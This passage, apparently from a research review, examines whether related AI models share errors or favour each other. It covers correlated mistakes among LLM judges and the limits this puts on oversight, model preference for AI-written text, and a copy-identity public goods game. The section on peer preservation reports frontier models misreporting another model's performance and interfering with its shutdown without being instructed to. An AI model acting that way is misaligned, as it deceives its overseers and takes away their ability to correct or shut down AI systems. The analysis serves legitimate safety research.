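where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 / 4.128 = 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

Family made little difference to the correlation between judges. The two same-family pairs, from OpenAI and Meta, had correlations of 0.437 and 0.435, while pairs from different families averaged 0.389. The three highest correlations were all between models from different developers, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.603. The gap between same-family and different-family pairs was larger, at 0.109, when the same judges chose the better of two answers in another benchmark. Two same-family pairs are too few to estimate the effect of family in general.

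A simple calculation shows what these correlations mean for oversight. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of faults. The chance that both miss the same fault is

0.1² + r × 0.1 × 0.9

If the two models' errors are independent, 1% of faults get past both. That share rises to 4.5% with the average correlation between families and 4.9% with the average correlation within a family. Replacing one model with a model from another family would therefore prevent only a small part of these shared misses.

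Models can make the same errors because they learned the same misconception from similar data, or because they interpret a task in the same unusual way. In Kohli's test, about half of the errors on items that every judge got wrong came from calling two sentences contradictory, although only 16.5% of all items were contradictions. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Goel and colleagues found that strong models from different developers also share mistakes, which fits the same pattern.

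Some of the errors may be reasonable disagreements with the human majority, since a third of the items came from those that annotators disagreed on most. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges still provided only 2.67 effective votes.

### Models that protect other models

A checker that detects a fault may not report it if the report would harm another model. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown if done properly. All eight models tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes protected the other model, for example by misreporting its performance or interfering with the shutdown. They had no instructions to do so, only information about their past dealings with the other model.

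Models protected another model at rates of up to 99% when it had been cooperative. They still protected it, though less often, when it had been uncooperative. The paper's abstract does not specify whether the protected model was a copy, a relative or a stranger, or whether this affected the rates. The reported effect of cooperativeness is therefore not evidence that models protect their own family.

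*Peer Preservation in LLMs: A Replication and Deep Dive* confirmed the effect of past cooperation in most scenarios. It also replaced the threatened model with a human employee who would lose their job, keeping the history of cooperation the same. Four models protected the human about as much as the AI, with no significant difference. With about 50 runs per condition, a single comparison could miss a difference of up to 20 points. Still, the result is evidence against a special loyalty to AI, though it doesn't show whether a model would give its own copy extra protection.

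The cause of this protective behavior is unknown. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) lists possible explanations that include role-playing, patterns in the training data, and safety training that taught too broad an idea of harm. None of these requires the two models to be related. Researchers could test whether kinship matters by keeping the other model's record fixed and changing only whether the prompt describes that model as a copy, a relative or an unrelated model.

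### Playing against "yourself"

An economic game offers a more direct test of cooperation with a supposed copy. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had pairs of models play 20 rounds of a public goods game. In each round a player receives 10 points and decides how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally:

points gained = (10 − own contribution) + 1.6 × (both contributions) / 2

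Each point contributed returns only 0.8 points to the giver, so a selfish player keeps everything. But if both players contribute everything, each gains 16 points instead of 10.

GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B. The prompt described the opponent as another AI agent in half of the games and falsely gave it the player's own model name in the other half. Players also got instructions to put the common good first, instructions to put their own gain first, or only the rules. A second experiment used reworded prompts that no longer repeated the rules every round or asked for reasoning. The table shows how much giving the opponent the player's own name changed the average contribution, in points, when both players had the same kind of instructions.

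| Player | Common good, first experiment | Rules only, first experiment | Own gain, first experiment | Common good, second experiment | Rules only, second experiment | Own gain, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | +0.51 | +2.98 | −0.47 | +0.30 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | +0.47 | +3.25 | −0.26 | +0.18 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.19 | +1.96 | +0.35 | −0.17 | −0.47 |
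| Qwen3 235B | −2.83 | +0.11 | +2.64 | −0.08 | −0.40 | −0.63 |

In the first experiment, when the name was present, the models gave less if told to serve the common good and more if told to serve themselves. The name seems to have weakened whichever instruction the model had received. Loyalty to a copy should instead raise contributions under all instructions.

The layout of the prompts may explain this. The instruction about the common good or personal gain came first when the opponent was "another AI agent", but came after the name when the opponent had the player's name. A less prominent instruction might have less effect, whatever the name. The rules-only prompts in the first experiment avoid this problem, and with them the name raised contributions by at most about half a point. The effects in the second experiment were mostly small and varied in direction.

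Even a large increase in cooperation between copies wouldn't prove loyalty, because self-interest could also explain it. A player that correctly expects a copy to make the same choice will get 10 + 0.6C points by contributing C, so it does best by contributing everything.

### A general preference for AI-written text

Models also favor text by unrelated models over human text, which can look like a preference for relatives. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had five models choose between paired products, research papers or films. Both options in a pair were the same item, described once by a human and once by a model. The models saw each pair in both orders.

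| Item, described by GPT-4 | Humans choosing the AI version | Models choosing the AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% |
| Research papers | 61% | 78% |
| Films | 58% | 70% |

The gap suggests the models weren't simply responding to better writing. But only 13 people took part, six for each type of item, so the human figures are rough. For GPT-3.5's film descriptions, humans and models chose the AI version about equally often.

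If an experiment includes only a model's own text and human text, this general preference can be mistaken for self-preference. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* separates the two by comparing how often models chose their own text over human text with how often they chose other models' text over human text. The difference was 1.3 percentage points for products, −1.0 for papers and 5.4 for films. The combined difference was 1.9 points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The analysis would probably have detected an advantage of 5 points but could easily have missed one of 2 or 3. The paper's author runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but the data are public.

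GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only two models that shared a developer, chose each other's text 2.2 points less often than expected. A result from one related pair is only weak evidence against family preference.

In the reanalysis, the models' preference for their own text seemed highly significant when every choice counted as a separate observation. It was no longer significant once the analysis allowed for variation between combinations of chooser and writer. *CAREBench* has only 15 combinations of judge and response model, including three in which a model grades itself, so its very small p-value (2 × 10⁻⁹) may also overstate the certainty of its result.

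An experiment by Tan and colleagues, which the reanalysis also covers, gave a different result. Models answered questions using one passage found by search and one written by a model, and they relied more on passages that they or their own family had written. The family effect was 16 points but not statistically significant. These passages could contain the writer's own beliefs about the answer, whereas the descriptions of a given product, paper or film all drew on the same item. Agreement about facts could therefore explain why family seemed to matter in this experiment and not in the other.

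### Coordination among related systems

These results don't show that related AI systems will recognize one another and work together against their users. Potter and colleagues found that models can protect another model without being told to, but the influence they report is past cooperation, which unrelated models can also share. Using a checker from a different developer is therefore not enough to prevent this behavior.

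Related systems could cause harm by acting alike, even without coordinating. Copies of one model that receive similar inputs will often make the same choice, and a checker with the same blind spot will approve it. From the outside, this may look like coordination. Separating the systems would prevent them from exchanging messages but would not make their errors independent.

In the public goods game, a false statement about the opponent's identity changed average contributions by up to about four points out of ten, with the largest changes when the two players had different instructions. Telling agents that they are working with copies of themselves could make them more or less cooperative, so developers would need to test the exact prompts they plan to use.
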